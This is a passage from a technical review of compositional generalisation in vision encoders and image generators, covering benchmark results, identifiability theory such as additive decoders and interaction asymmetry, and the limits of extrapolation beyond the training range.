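A second result concerns how many numbers a code needs. For k factors the minimum is k, however many values each factor has. Ten sizes, for example, can lie at the points 0 to 9 on one line. A linear readout that gives size j the score

j × z − j²/2

for a code z always picks the size nearest to z. The 2025 proof did not cover such an arrangement, but the new result shows that it is no obstacle to classifying every combination correctly.

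### How closely real encoders match

Uselis and colleagues then measured how well the codes of pretrained encoders fit a sum of vectors, one for each factor value. They tested several versions of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) on dSprites, MPI3D and a set of rendered animals. An R² score of 1 means that the sum accounts for the whole code. Before computing the score, they removed the parts of the code that the readouts do not use and rescaled the rest so that a few large directions could not dominate.

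The encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Every encoder beat the baseline on the same dataset, but since the baseline reached 0.42, a moderate score can arise without any learning. The directions fit the theory better, as vectors for different factors had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network.

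The researchers also trained linear readouts on 10% of all combinations and tested them on others. Readouts from encoders with a better fit (higher R²) were more accurate on all three datasets, and an untrained network came lowest on both measures. The pattern held when the researchers varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9% of combinations.

This supports the theory but does not show that the structure causes the success. Better encoders may score higher on both measures for other reasons, and the R² score again includes the codes of unseen combinations. The accuracy test is also fairly easy on dSprites, because a random tenth of the combinations of six factors still includes nearly every pair of values.

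### Viewing directions beyond the training cameras

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested frozen models on viewing direction, a factor that affects the whole picture. Each scene shows a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor, and the camera moves around them. The renderer adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep the centres of both spheres at the same pixels. A readout therefore cannot infer the viewing direction from the spheres' positions and has to use cues such as apparent size, shading and shadows.

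Four of the eight models are image generators. The other four are the encoders CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE (which learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures). For each model, Ding trained a linear readout on the codes at the two spheres to predict the cosine and sine of the viewing direction. Using these instead of the angle avoids the jump in the label between 359 and 0 degrees.

The training cameras moved along six circles, and the test cameras along four ellipses around spheres in new scenes. Ding counted a test view as outside the training coverage if no training camera was closer to the test camera than half the distance between the spheres. Random guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

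Seven of the eight readouts were off by only 6 to 8 degrees outside the coverage, and the eighth, for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, was off by 22 degrees. For comparison, Ding trained a small network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows. Its error was 2.4 degrees inside the coverage, matching the models, but 63 degrees outside. The models' codes therefore contain direction in a form that carries over to new camera positions, while these measurements alone do not.

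The test is closer to the benchmark's composition split than to its extrapolation split. The training circles pass through both spheres, so training includes viewing directions from the far side of the pair, but only at short range.

The success also depends on the objects. The table gives average errors in degrees for DINOv2 and for the network trained on measurements.

| Objects in the scene | DINOv2, inside coverage | DINOv2, outside | Measurements, outside |
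|---|---|---|---|
| spheres | 2.6 | 6.8 | 63.4 |
| spheres, with the light moved between scenes | 2.4 | 6.9 | 67.5 |
| cylinders | 1.2 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| cubes lined up with the pair | 2.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| shapes, colours, floor and light all varied | 6.5 | 34.3 | 76.5 |
| scans of household objects | 10.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

DINOv2 is most accurate on cylinders inside the coverage but does badly on those outside it. Ding's explanation is that the visible top of a cylinder reliably indicates direction among the training cameras but also changes with camera height. Every test view outside the coverage has a camera elevation that the training set lacks near that viewing direction, so a readout that relies on the cylinder's top will go wrong, much as one that relies on a shortcut does. The data cannot separate the effect of elevation from that of distance to the training cameras.

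On scans of real objects, the encoder MAE and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 did best outside the coverage, with errors of 22 and 14 degrees respectively. The good result for spheres therefore does not hold in general.

Ding's study also found that models with more regular codes did not always generalise better. In all eight models, a change of direction shifted the difference between the two spheres' codes in much the same way in every scene, which resembles a linear factorisation. This pattern was strongest in Stable Diffusion 3, whose readout extrapolated worst, and only moderate in MAE, whose readout extrapolated best. However, Ding chose the layers for the two measurements separately, so the measurements do not describe exactly the same codes.

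### Held out from what?

An experimenter who trains a network from scratch decides which combinations to leave out. A pretrained encoder has also trained on whatever its pretraining collection contained, which usually nobody can list. OpenAI, for example, has not released the pictures on which it trained CLIP. An experimenter can keep blue hearts out of the readout's training set, but the encoder may already have trained on thousands of them. Ding limits the claim to the readout because the pretraining pictures may well include similar viewpoints.

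Possible overlap with the pretraining data makes successes harder to interpret than failures. If a readout on CLIP's codes recognises a withheld combination, the encoder may have learned to treat the factors separately, or it may have trained on that combination. If the readout fails, whatever relevant pretraining the encoder had was not enough. The imperfect scores on FunnySprites are therefore sound evidence of a limit, but the scores above 90% on some factors do not show that an encoder can handle combinations it has never encountered.

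*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) avoids this problem by training CLIP on a collection whose contents the researchers control. The study withheld either a whole domain (a style of picture, such as sketches) or only certain pairs of domain and object class. It found that CLIP needs a diverse set of training domains to succeed at either test, which agrees with the results on coverage in networks trained from scratch.

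Models sometimes did worse on withheld pairs than on withheld domains. This is surprising, since a model trained on sketches of cats should find sketches of dogs easier than a model that has never trained on a sketch. The shortcut available in the two-factor grids could explain it, since only a model trained on sketches can learn that sketches never show dogs.

The alternative is to leave the collection as it is and count what it contains. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) takes this approach and finds that how often things occur in the pretraining data predicts how well CLIP handles new combinations of them. If CLIP had learned rules that apply equally to all combinations, this frequency should matter little. The finding suggests that what looks like generalisation in a pretrained model depends partly on how much relevant material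 it trained on. The correlation doesn't establish that frequency is the cause, though, because things that people photograph often may also be easier to recognise.

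## Do image generators fail in the same way?

An image generator takes factor values and returns a picture, which is the reverse of what a recognition model does, so it has to learn g, the process that makes the pictures, instead of g⁻¹. Researchers can test it on unseen values by training it on circles of radius up to 20 pixels and then having it draw one of radius 25. For unseen combinations, they can train it on red squares and green hearts and then have it draw a red heart.

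Generating images from factors, instead of predicting factors from images, avoids the problem of ambiguous angles. A square looks the same at several angles, so a generator is right whichever of them it draws. But the experimenter then has to measure the factors in the generated image.

Most of the generators tested in this way are diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to each picture, given the noisy picture and its factor values. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

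### Unseen values of one factor

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* Each model controlled one factor and trained on 10,000 pictures, 64 pixels on a side, of plain circles or, for rotation, arrows. The researchers then requested each test value 20 times and measured the results with simple image processing:

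- *Size*: the drawn shape must overlap at least 90% with the ideal circle, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius.
- *Position*: the centre must lie within 2 pixels of the requested point.
- *Rotation*: the best-matching arrow template must be within 5 degrees of the requested angle.
- *Count*: the number of separate objects must be exactly right.

These measures scored correctly drawn pictures at 100%, so low scores reflect the models' errors. Every model scored 100% on its training values. The table compares the other scores, in percent, with those of a hypothetical model that always draws the nearest trained value.

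| Factor | Trained values | Out-of-range values | Unseen middle: model | Unseen middle: nearest value | Out of range: model | Out of range: nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| size | radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4, 21 to 30 | 96.8 | about 70 | 51.5 | 7.1 |
| position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels further out | 97.4 | 100 | 29.7 | 0 |
| rotation | 45° to 315° | the remaining 89 angles | 100 | 100 | 68.0 | 11.2 |
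| count | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8, 9 | none | none | 52.5 | 0 |

The generators do well on unseen middle values, partly because the test is easy. Trained angles are one degree apart and trained positions 1.16 pixels apart, so copying the nearest trained value always counts as correct. The size model does better than copying would, so it is really interpolating. Sethi and colleagues also trained three single models on angles 30 degrees apart, so that each unseen middle angle was 15 degrees from its neighbours. Their average errors were 2.6, 3.1 and 10.6 degrees. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) also reports that diffusion models can draw intermediate values of an attribute when the training pictures clearly exclude them. Recognition models did as well on dSprites but not on the robot arm, and no generator here was tested on anything as complicated as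 the arm.

The average score outside the training range depends on how far the test goes. For size, every run drew radii 3 and 24 correctly at least half the time, and every run failed at radius 1 and from radius 27 up. Stopping the test at radius 25 raised the score from 51.5% to about 77%. The limits also moved with the training range. A model trained on radii 9 to 16 worked from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 worked from 7 to at least 32.

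Beyond these limits, large circles turned squarish and distant circles landed too close to the centre, usually just outside the trained area. The generators went slightly past their training range but not far enough, much as recognition models under-predict. They beat the nearest-value rule on all four factors, whereas most recognition networks on the restricted dSprites scored below a rule that never predicts past the edge of the training range. The two comparisons use different scores, so they do not prove that generators extrapolate better.

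The rotation score does not show how much individual runs varied. Ten models that differed only in their random seed all had average errors of about 0.3 degrees inside the training range. Outside it, four were nearly perfect, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees on average, and three by more than 40 degrees. Near 0 degrees, the worst drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. The random seed, rather than the training pictures, evidently determines how a model behaves outside the training range.

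Rotation is also not a pure test of extrapolation. The model received the sine and cosine of the angle, which made 359 and 0 degrees neighbours, so the withheld angles had trained angles on both sides. This may be why rotation is the only factor that some runs solved completely.

### Counting beyond the training range

The count model's results also varied between runs. One of three runs failed at every out-of-range count except 0, while another usually drew 1, 8 and 9 objects correctly but put one to three objects in a picture that should have been empty.

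*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested models that were told where to put each object, rather than only how many to draw. The models trained on rendered scenes with one to three objects and then had to draw more. One model received a grid with a mark in each cell that should contain an object, and it could draw up to seven. Another received the same locations as a list of coordinates and could not go beyond three. The criterion was lenient, since a model only had to succeed sometimes at every number up to its limit.

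Bradley argues that the successful model generalised because it worked locally. Its prediction for a pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and location marks, so drawing a seventh object was the same problem as drawing the first. Bradley then rebuilt the list-fed model to enforce this locality, and it reached nine objects. Locality had turned the test into one of familiar values (a mark in a cell) in a new combination.

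### How the design of the model matters

Sethi and colleagues changed one design choice at a time. The table gives out-of-range accuracy in percent.

| Model | Size | Position | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline (22 million weights) | 51.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| factor value adjusts the network's internal signals | 31.0 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 72.5 |
| trained on compressed codes instead of pixels | 7.1 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 48.8 |
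| 306 million weights | 44.5 | 42.5 | 62.0 | 72.1 |

A network fourteen times larger helped with position and count but not with size or rotation, and the differences between seeds were often as large as the gains. Raising the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 made no difference beyond noise on any factor.

The model may have done poorly with compressed codes because it divided each picture into only 16 pieces, while the pixel model used 1,024. With 64 pieces, the result for size improved to 36.1%, but the result for rotation stayed at 18.5%. On pictures of 128 pixels a side, a compressed model with 64 pieces matched the pixel models on size and position.

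The encoding of the factor value had a large effect. The baseline multiplies the number by learned weights, so a larger radius moves the input steadily in one direction. Encoding the number as a set of waves of different frequencies, as is common in transformers, reduced out-of-range accuracy on size to 7.1%, exactly what copying the nearest radius would give.

Results were even worse when the number was replaced with a sentence stating it, encoded by CLIP's text encoder. Accuracy on the unseen middle sizes fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, and on out-of-range sizes to 0%, although the model still drew every trained size correctly. This was a single run, but it suggests that interpolation is easy for a generator only if nearby values are encoded as nearby inputs.

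### Unseen combinations

Much of this work follows the experiment in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023). Each picture shows a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The model trained on four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one factor. Four is the smallest number from which an additive code could supply the rest.

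The model first learned the combinations it was trained on, then those that differ from them in one factor. The ability to generate the small blue triangle, which differs in two, came last and appeared suddenly, around the 40th pass through the data. Like exact-match accuracy, the score requires all three factors to be right, so steady progress on each can look like a jump. When accuracy on each factor rises from 50% to 90%, the score rises from 12.5% to 73%.

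Okawa and colleagues replaced the small red circle in the training set with a small blue triangle, so that every small object was a triangle. (Their list of training combinations also describes the blue circle as small, but their account of the failure requires a large one.) The model then drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles. Four combinations are still enough for an additive code here, because the effect of size is what remains of the small blue triangle after subtracting the effects of shape and colour. The model instead learned the simpler rule that small objects are triangles. Further training on a missing combination did not fix this, and sometimes it erased what the model had already learned.

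Image generators, like recognition models, handle unseen combinations better when they train on more of the possible combinations. Sethi and colleagues trained generators on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, keeping the total number of pictures fixed. Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose with the number of combinations in training, even though there were fewer pictures of each. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently help.

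In a larger set of runs, each with about 15,000 pictures, the number of colours that a shape appeared in mattered more than the percentage:

| Colours seen with each shape, on average | Coverage | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 38% to 42% |
| 4 | 25% or 50% | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 50% or 75% | 100% |

At 25% coverage, four shapes and eight colours gave 38%, while eight shapes and sixteen colours gave 100%, though the 100% figure comes from one run.

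Image generators combine some pairs of factors much better than others. They combine colour and position almost perfectly even at 25% coverage. For shape and position, shape accuracy is only 12.9% at 25% coverage, and it takes 75% coverage to reach 100%. For shape and size, accuracy at 75% coverage is still 93.7% on shape and 72.3% on size. Recognition networks also had the most trouble with shape and size. Some of the generators' errors come from the labels, because the same size number gives a triangle and a circle different areas. Two thirds of the size errors were triangles of one radius drawn about 8% too large.

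### One factor out of range

In recognition models, an unfamiliar value of one factor mostly doesn't affect predictions of the others. Generators behave the same way, except when the unfamiliar factor is position. Sethi and colleagues trained one model on four factors together, then requested images with one factor at a time outside its training range. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Out of range | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
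|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (unseen combinations only) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| size | 54.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| position | 79.5 | 0 | 32.0 | 100 |

When position was out of range, 65% of the pictures contained an object that matched none of the shapes. A generator has to draw the outline at the requested position, so it may be unable to reliably draw a triangle where no training picture had an object. Colour doesn't depend on the outline, which would explain why it stayed accurate. Two models trained on three factors showed the same pattern, with shape accuracy falling to 20% in one and 60% in the other.

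### Continuous and discrete training

Image generators also differ in what they learn to predict. Diffusion models predict continuous numbers. MaskGIT replaces each patch of a picture with an entry from a fixed codebook, hides some entries, and learns to choose the missing ones, which is a classification task. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the design of Okawa and colleagues. On the combination two changes away from training, the diffusion model scored 96.9% and MaskGIT 0.7%.

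To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time. A diffusion model still succeeded when it used codes from a compressor trained with a codebook, and so did a model that predicted hidden patches as continuous numbers. Accuracy dropped when the model had to choose among codebook entries. Changing the learning rate, depth or training time did not fix the problem in MaskGIT, but adding a continuous training objective recovered some of the lost accuracy.

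Their test on Shapes3D allows a rough comparison with recognition. They marked three of the ten object colours, one of the three shapes and two of the eight sizes as "upper" values, and trained on the 190 of 240 combinations that contain at most one upper value. A separate classifier checked the generated images.

| Upper values in the combination | In training? | Diffusion model | MaskGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
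| none | yes | 100% | 94.7% |
| one | yes | 100% | 94% to 97% |
| two | no | 100% | 59% to 79% |
| three | no | 100% | 30% |

This is almost the same as the c = 1 split of the 2025 benchmark, on which ordinary recognition networks scored between 74% and 88% on Shapes3D. Those networks had to correctly identify five factors from the pixels, whereas the diffusion model received three factors as separate inputs.

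Separate inputs and continuous outputs are not enough by themselves. The decoder that Montero and colleagues trained on the true factor values had both but failed to draw withheld combinations. Farid and colleagues say they can only speculate about why the continuous objective helps.

The same study also found that the diffusion model's score on the most distant combination fell from 96.9% to 48.4% when the training text described the pictures instead of giving exact factor values. When the descriptions also left out some factors, the score fell to 1.6%. Captions on the web also leave out most of what a picture shows.

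### Combining at drawing time

Some researchers train a model on separate conditions and combine the conditions only when generating an image. To get a room with a couch and a coffee table, they add the model's predictions for "couch" and "coffee table" and subtract its prediction for the background. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) tested this on generated pictures of rooms, where only about 1.7% of the training pictures for each condition showed both objects.

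A couch and a wall painting sometimes appeared together, but often only one appeared. A couch and a coffee table, which need the same floor space, never appeared together, and the pictures were badly warped. The method drew both objects when pictures with both were common in training, provided the researchers also applied a correction that repeatedly discards unlikely intermediate pictures. When the combination was rare, the correction tended to make the results worse, because it amplified the model's errors where the model had little data. Soiffer and colleagues show sample pictures of the rooms rather than success rates, but they measured the same effect on simple two-dimensional distributions.

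### Text-to-image models

Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 klein. They asked for red circles with a given count, position or diameter, and for arrows pointing in a given direction. FLUX.2 klein did best, with 89.4% on position, 74.4% on direction and 58.0% on count.

No model beat chance on size. When the requested diameter grew by ten percentage points of the picture's width, the drawn diameter grew by less than one point. Captions probably seldom state a diameter, so the models had little from which to learn what the number means. This is not a failure to extrapolate, since circles of every size must be common in the training collections. The result fits the experiment that used sentences in place of numbers, in which a model that could draw every trained size still failed on the sizes in between.

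## What would a model need to get unseen cases right?

Part of the difficulty with unseen pictures comes from the training set, whatever network is used. A training set usually fits more than one rule for drawing pictures from their factors, and these rules can give different results for exactly the pictures that the experimenter withheld. To get those pictures right, a model therefore needs information or assumptions that the training pictures do not supply.

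### Two rules for the same training pictures

Consider again the grid of three colours and three shapes whose training set lacks the red heart, the green square and the blue ellipse. Let A(colour, shape) be the picture that an ordinary drawing program makes, and define a second program

B(colour, shape) = A(colour, shape) + h(colour, shape)

The term h is an interaction because it depends on colour and shape jointly. It is zero for the six training pairs. For "red, heart" it equals the picture of a green square minus the picture of a red heart, and for "green, square" it equals the reverse. Program B therefore draws a green square for "red, heart" and a red heart for "green, square".

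Both programs produce identical training images and labels. But a test picture of a red heart has the label "red, heart" if A made it and "green, square" if B did. A model cannot learn which label is right from more pictures of the six training pairs.

The benchmark's own splits leave the same freedom. In the composition split of dSprites, let a, b and c be the indices of orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The term

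max(0, a − 3) × max(0, b − 2) × max(0, c − 2)

is zero in all 192,312 training pictures and at least 1 in every test picture. A program that dims the shape as this term grows fits the training set perfectly. Assuming that pictures change smoothly does not exclude it, since cubing each of the three factors removes the kinks.

The extrapolation split tests values beyond the training range, which stops at column 24. Program A always puts the shape in the column that the label gives. Program B does the same up to column 24 and then moves the shape two columns for each step in the label, so the label 26 puts it in column 28. A model whose answers rise by half a label per column past column 24 is exactly right for B's pictures but wrong for A's.

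Nobody would expect program B, but the reason is our experience with drawing programs, not anything in the training set. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that a model can work out unseen combinations only if the true rule belongs to a family in which any two rules that agree on the training combinations also agree on all the others. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) makes the same point about data collected under a limited set of conditions.

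Choosing such a family is an assumption, and it can come from any of the sources of inductive bias described earlier. The training algorithm may also happen to select the right rule among those that fit the training data, but this is unreliable, since image generators that differed only in their random seed behaved very differently at angles beyond those they were trained on.

### Assumptions that settle unseen combinations

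The simplest useful assumption is that a picture is a sum of parts, each depending on its own group of factors:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

Here z₁ might hold all the properties of one object and z₂ all those of another. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a decoder of this form, trained with an encoder to reconstruct unlabelled images, can generate every combination of parts it has seen separately. The proof requires perfect reconstruction, parts that vary in a sufficiently nonlinear way, and training combinations that form one connected region.

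One experiment compared an additive decoder with an ordinary one on pictures of two balls at varying heights. No training picture had both balls in the upper half. When both balls were high, the rank correlation between the codes and the true heights averaged about 0.90 with the additive decoder and 0.74 with the ordinary one. Only the additive decoder could draw such pictures.

Additivity works for separate objects but not for the properties of a single object. Suppose that training has squares on the left and ellipses on both sides. If shape and position were additive, the picture of a square on the right would be

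square on the left − ellipse on the left + ellipse on the right

This sum is an ellipse on the right, with slivers on the left where the two outlines differ. Lachapelle and colleagues would put the shape and position of one object in the same group, and the guarantee does not cover unseen combinations within a group. They also point out that an additive decoder cannot draw one object hiding another.

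Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow more complicated pictures by assuming that the designer knows how the parts combine:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each φ draws one part and C combines them, for example by laying one shape over another. A model with the right C only has to learn the φ's. The theorem requires every value of each part to occur in training, in enough different combinations to show the part completely. If one shape hides another, every pixel of the hidden shape must be visible in some training picture.

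In their experiment, networks had to draw two overlapping shapes, given the shapes' properties. One shape was limited to one or two settings, while the other varied freely. The table gives R² for the drawn pixels over all possible combinations. The last two rows are for cases that violate the theorem's conditions.

| Network and training set | R² |
|---|---|
| ordinary network | −0.50 |
| network with the right C | 0.95 |
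| the same, with some positions of one shape missing | 0.90 |
| the same, with the two shapes always in similar places | 0.59 |

The ordinary network had about as many weights as the structured one and fitted familiar combinations equally well. When some positions were missing from training, the structured network failed at exactly those positions. Another variant, which also predicted each part's transparency, scored 0.98 although no training set could meet the theorem's conditions for it. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

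This assumption could in principle handle a square on the right. If C shifts an outline by a given number of columns, the model can learn the square's outline from examples on the left and the shift from the ellipses. But the designer has to know about the shift, and this kind of knowledge is harder to get for factors like the pose of an arm.

The third family does not require a known C, but it limits how strongly the parts may interact. It comes from Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, whose starting point is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They call the group of numbers that describes one concept a slot. The formula adds a polynomial to the sum:

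f(z) = f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K) + Σ c_α z^α

Each z^α is a product of at most n numbers, drawn from different slots, and each c_α is a fixed picture. With n = 1 no products remain and the rule is additive. With n = 2 and two slots of one number each, a and b, it becomes

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + c × a × b

Four training pictures then reveal c, because

f(a, b) − f(a, b₀) − f(a₀, b) + f(a₀, b₀) = c × (a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

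Once c is known, the same equation gives the picture for an unseen pair (a, b) if the other three pictures occur in training. The assumption rules out the trick with max(0, …), since a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. Brady and colleagues prove the result for n up to 2 and expect it to hold for larger n. Their experiments test how well a model separates objects, not how it handles unseen combinations.

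If only one factor at a time departs from zero in training, a × b is always zero, so the training pictures contain no information about c. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) works out when training data of this kind still determine the full range of combinations, for processes in which random noise passes through the same nonlinear functions as the inputs.

### Which benchmark factors fit

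Sharp outlines are the main problem for both the sum and the low-degree polynomial. As a shape moves across a dSprites image, a pixel switches from black to white and back at positions that depend on the shape and its size. A low-degree polynomial cannot be zero over most of a range and jump in a narrow strip.

Camera height in MPI3D probably violates the assumption more thoroughly. Raising the camera moves the object and the arm in the picture and changes which of their faces are visible, and the size of these changes depends on the arm's pose. Occlusion adds further abrupt changes, because a small movement of the arm can hide part of the object.

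| Pair of factors | Does the picture follow a sum? | Recognition of unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| floor and wall colour (Shapes3D) | nearly, each colours its own region | good |
| size and object colour (Shapes3D) | no, size determines which pixels take the colour | good |
| shape and size (dSprites) | no, both change the outline | very poor |
| the two arm joints (MPI3D) | no, the arm swings across the picture | poor |

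In the second row, networks coped with new pairs of size and colour even though the picture is not a sum of separate size and colour effects, perhaps because the colour is visible at the object's centre whatever its size. A model may therefore still succeed by another route when the assumption fails, but success is no longer guaranteed.

### Constraining a decoder or an encoder

These assumptions describe how factors produce images, whereas a recognition model infers factors from images. Brady and colleagues (2026) ask whether the assumptions are as easy to impose on an encoder as on a decoder.

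For a decoder the constraint is simple. In the additive case, changing one slot must change the picture by the same amount whatever the other slots contain. For any two slots k and l,

∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l = 0

An engineer can build the decoder as a sum, or add a penalty that pushes these derivatives towards zero. The penalty also works for unseen combinations, because their codes are new pairings of familiar slot values.

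An encoder's answer for one slot must follow the pixel changes that this slot causes and ignore those that other slots cause. These changes differ from picture to picture, and the designer has no pictures of the unseen combinations. Brady and colleagues formalise this by treating realistic pictures as a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. If a picture has at least as many pixel values as the cube of the number of latent numbers (the numbers that generate it), the correct encoder's first and second derivatives at a point can take almost any values. Seven latent numbers require 343 pixel values, and a dSprites picture has 4,096. The derivatives are constrained only along the surface, whose shape is unknown where there are no training pictures.

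This argument concerns exact guarantees, so it does not rule out encoder designs that help, such as Attribute Invariant Networks, which give each factor its own first layer. It fits Montero and colleagues' finding that an encoder misplaced withheld combinations even when its frozen decoder had been trained on all of them.

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues had already proved that a version of the same problem exists in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023). An additive decoder draws unseen combinations correctly, but ordinary training does not force the encoder to invert the decoder on those combinations. Their remedy is to shuffle slots from different training pictures, decode the new combination, and train the encoder to recover the shuffled slots. The 2026 paper calls this *replay*. It also uses *search*, which starts from the encoder's guess at the code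 for a test picture and adjusts it step by step until the decoder's picture matches.

### Encoders against inverted decoders

Brady and colleagues tested both approaches on photorealistic renderings of two animals against a background, with 32 kinds of animal, five textures and ten backgrounds. An answer was correct only if it got the background and both animals right. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations, in percent, for encoders trained from scratch. The last column is for the encoder of an autoencoder trained without labels, before any search or replay.

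| Unseen in training | Training pictures | Test pictures | Encoder trained on labels | Autoencoder's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal with background | 11,520 | 32,000 | 0.008 | 7.9 |
| animal with texture | 27,520 | 16,000 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| animal with animal | 21,760 | 21,760 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

All of these encoders scored at least 99.9% on familiar combinations. Part of the difference between the rows may come from the amount of training data, since the first set has only 26% of the pictures, but the amount of data cannot explain why new pairs of animals were easier than new textures. The animals in a picture never overlap, so each pixel depends on at most one animal, as with the floor and wall colours of Shapes3D.

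Replay raised the autoencoder's accuracy on new pairs of animal and background from 7.9% to 83.4% without any more rendered pictures, and search improved it further. Replay was impossible for new textures because an animal's slot includes its texture, so shuffling whole slots creates no new pairs of animal and texture. Search helped there too, but less.

These results are stronger evidence for inverting a decoder than for the formula. The decoder only approximated the formula, through a penalty that encouraged each pixel to draw on a single slot. A more flexible decoder without the penalty still reached 78.5% after replay. A convolutional decoder without slots in its code gained much less from search, so the division into slots may matter more than the exact limit on interactions.

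Pretraining also improved scores. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet did better on new backgrounds than those trained from scratch, and encoders pretrained on larger datasets, such as DINOv2, did better still. Brady and colleagues interpret this as scale making up for a missing assumption. However, the pretraining data may have included the withheld pairs, and the encoders also differ in architecture and training objective.

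Inverting a decoder is slow. A training step on 32 pictures took about 55 milliseconds for an encoder trained on labels and 366 for the autoencoder. Search took about 215 milliseconds per step, so 750 steps take about 160 seconds for 32 pictures, or about five seconds per picture. Brady and colleagues say their theory may not cover strong occlusion, complex shadows and reflections. They did not test photographs, whose factors are not fully known.

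### Values beyond the range

The guarantees for unseen combinations do not extend to unseen values. In a sum of one function per factor, f₁ is known only at the values of z₁ in training, and any choice of f₁ at other values still gives a sum. Extrapolation therefore needs an assumption about how each function behaves beyond the training values.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put a number on what the training range can reveal. Suppose that two processes differ there by a typical amount ε, and that a researcher has n examples with random noise of standard deviation σ. For at least one of the two processes, the chance of identifying it correctly is no more than

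Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 examples, ε = 0.001 and σ = 1, the limit is 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. The two column-drawing programs agree exactly up to column 24, so ε is 0 and the limit is 50% however many pictures there are.

A network can also extrapolate wrongly when the data could in principle determine the right answer. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on noise-free values of sin(x) between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. A network that received x had an average error of 156% of the typical true value. The same network had an error of 0.3% when it received sin(x) and cos(x) instead, although both versions fitted the training range equally well. These inputs build in the assumption that the function repeats, so every test input matches one from the training range, much as sine and cosine inputs gave withheld angles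 trained neighbours in the image generators. If the true function had been a ninth-degree polynomial that nearly matches the sine in the training range, the network with repeating inputs would have been off by almost 100%.

Aguilar and colleagues conclude that extrapolation needs all three of the following: inputs in a form that suits the true process, a model that can express the remaining relationship, and enough training data to determine that relationship. For example, suitable inputs alone were not enough when models trained on planets close to their stars had to predict a planet's orbital period from its distance and its star's mass.

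| Inputs | Model | Error on more distant planets |
|---|---|---|
| raw values | neural network | 79.0% |
| logarithms | neural network | 60.9% |
| logarithms | straight-line fit | 3.8% |

Kepler's third law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and only the straight-line model extrapolated it correctly. The number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of factors. In a test with d repeating variables, success took roughly 4ᵈ examples, which is 256 for four variables and about 65,000 for eight.

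Their one experiment on images used tumour samples from different hospitals, each with its own staining. A network trained on three hospitals separated tumour from normal tissue with an area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.998 on familiar hospitals and 0.754 on a new one. Converting all pictures to a common stain raised the score on the new hospital to 0.984. The conversion removes an unwanted factor, which is easier than identifying a value that never occurred in training. Standardising each picture's colour channels worked just as well, so the physical model of staining was not essential.

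For the benchmark's positions, a suitable assumption would be that each step to the right moves the outline by the same number of columns. This rules out the program that starts taking double steps after column 24. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) builds in an operator that shifts the internal code, trains it on some shifts and tests it on the others. Convolutional and rotation-equivariant networks have part of this assumption, but only in their filters, which may be why they did no better on the extrapolation splits. No assumption about pictures would help with olive, because its number in MPI3D follows no visible rule.

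A slightly wrong assumption can greatly increase a model's error outside the training range without worsening its ordinary test score. When Aguilar and colleagues gave a network repeating inputs whose frequency was 10% off, its error beyond the range rose from 0.008 to 0.258, while its error inside the range fell slightly. They recommend choosing between assumptions by testing them on data just outside the range used for fitting. In 300 trials on the sine function, this method picked the repeating inputs every time, whereas ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-back data from inside the range, picked them 81% of the time. An experimenter could do the same on dSprites by training on the three smallest sizes and choosing the model that best predicts the fourth, keeping the two withheld sizes for the final test.
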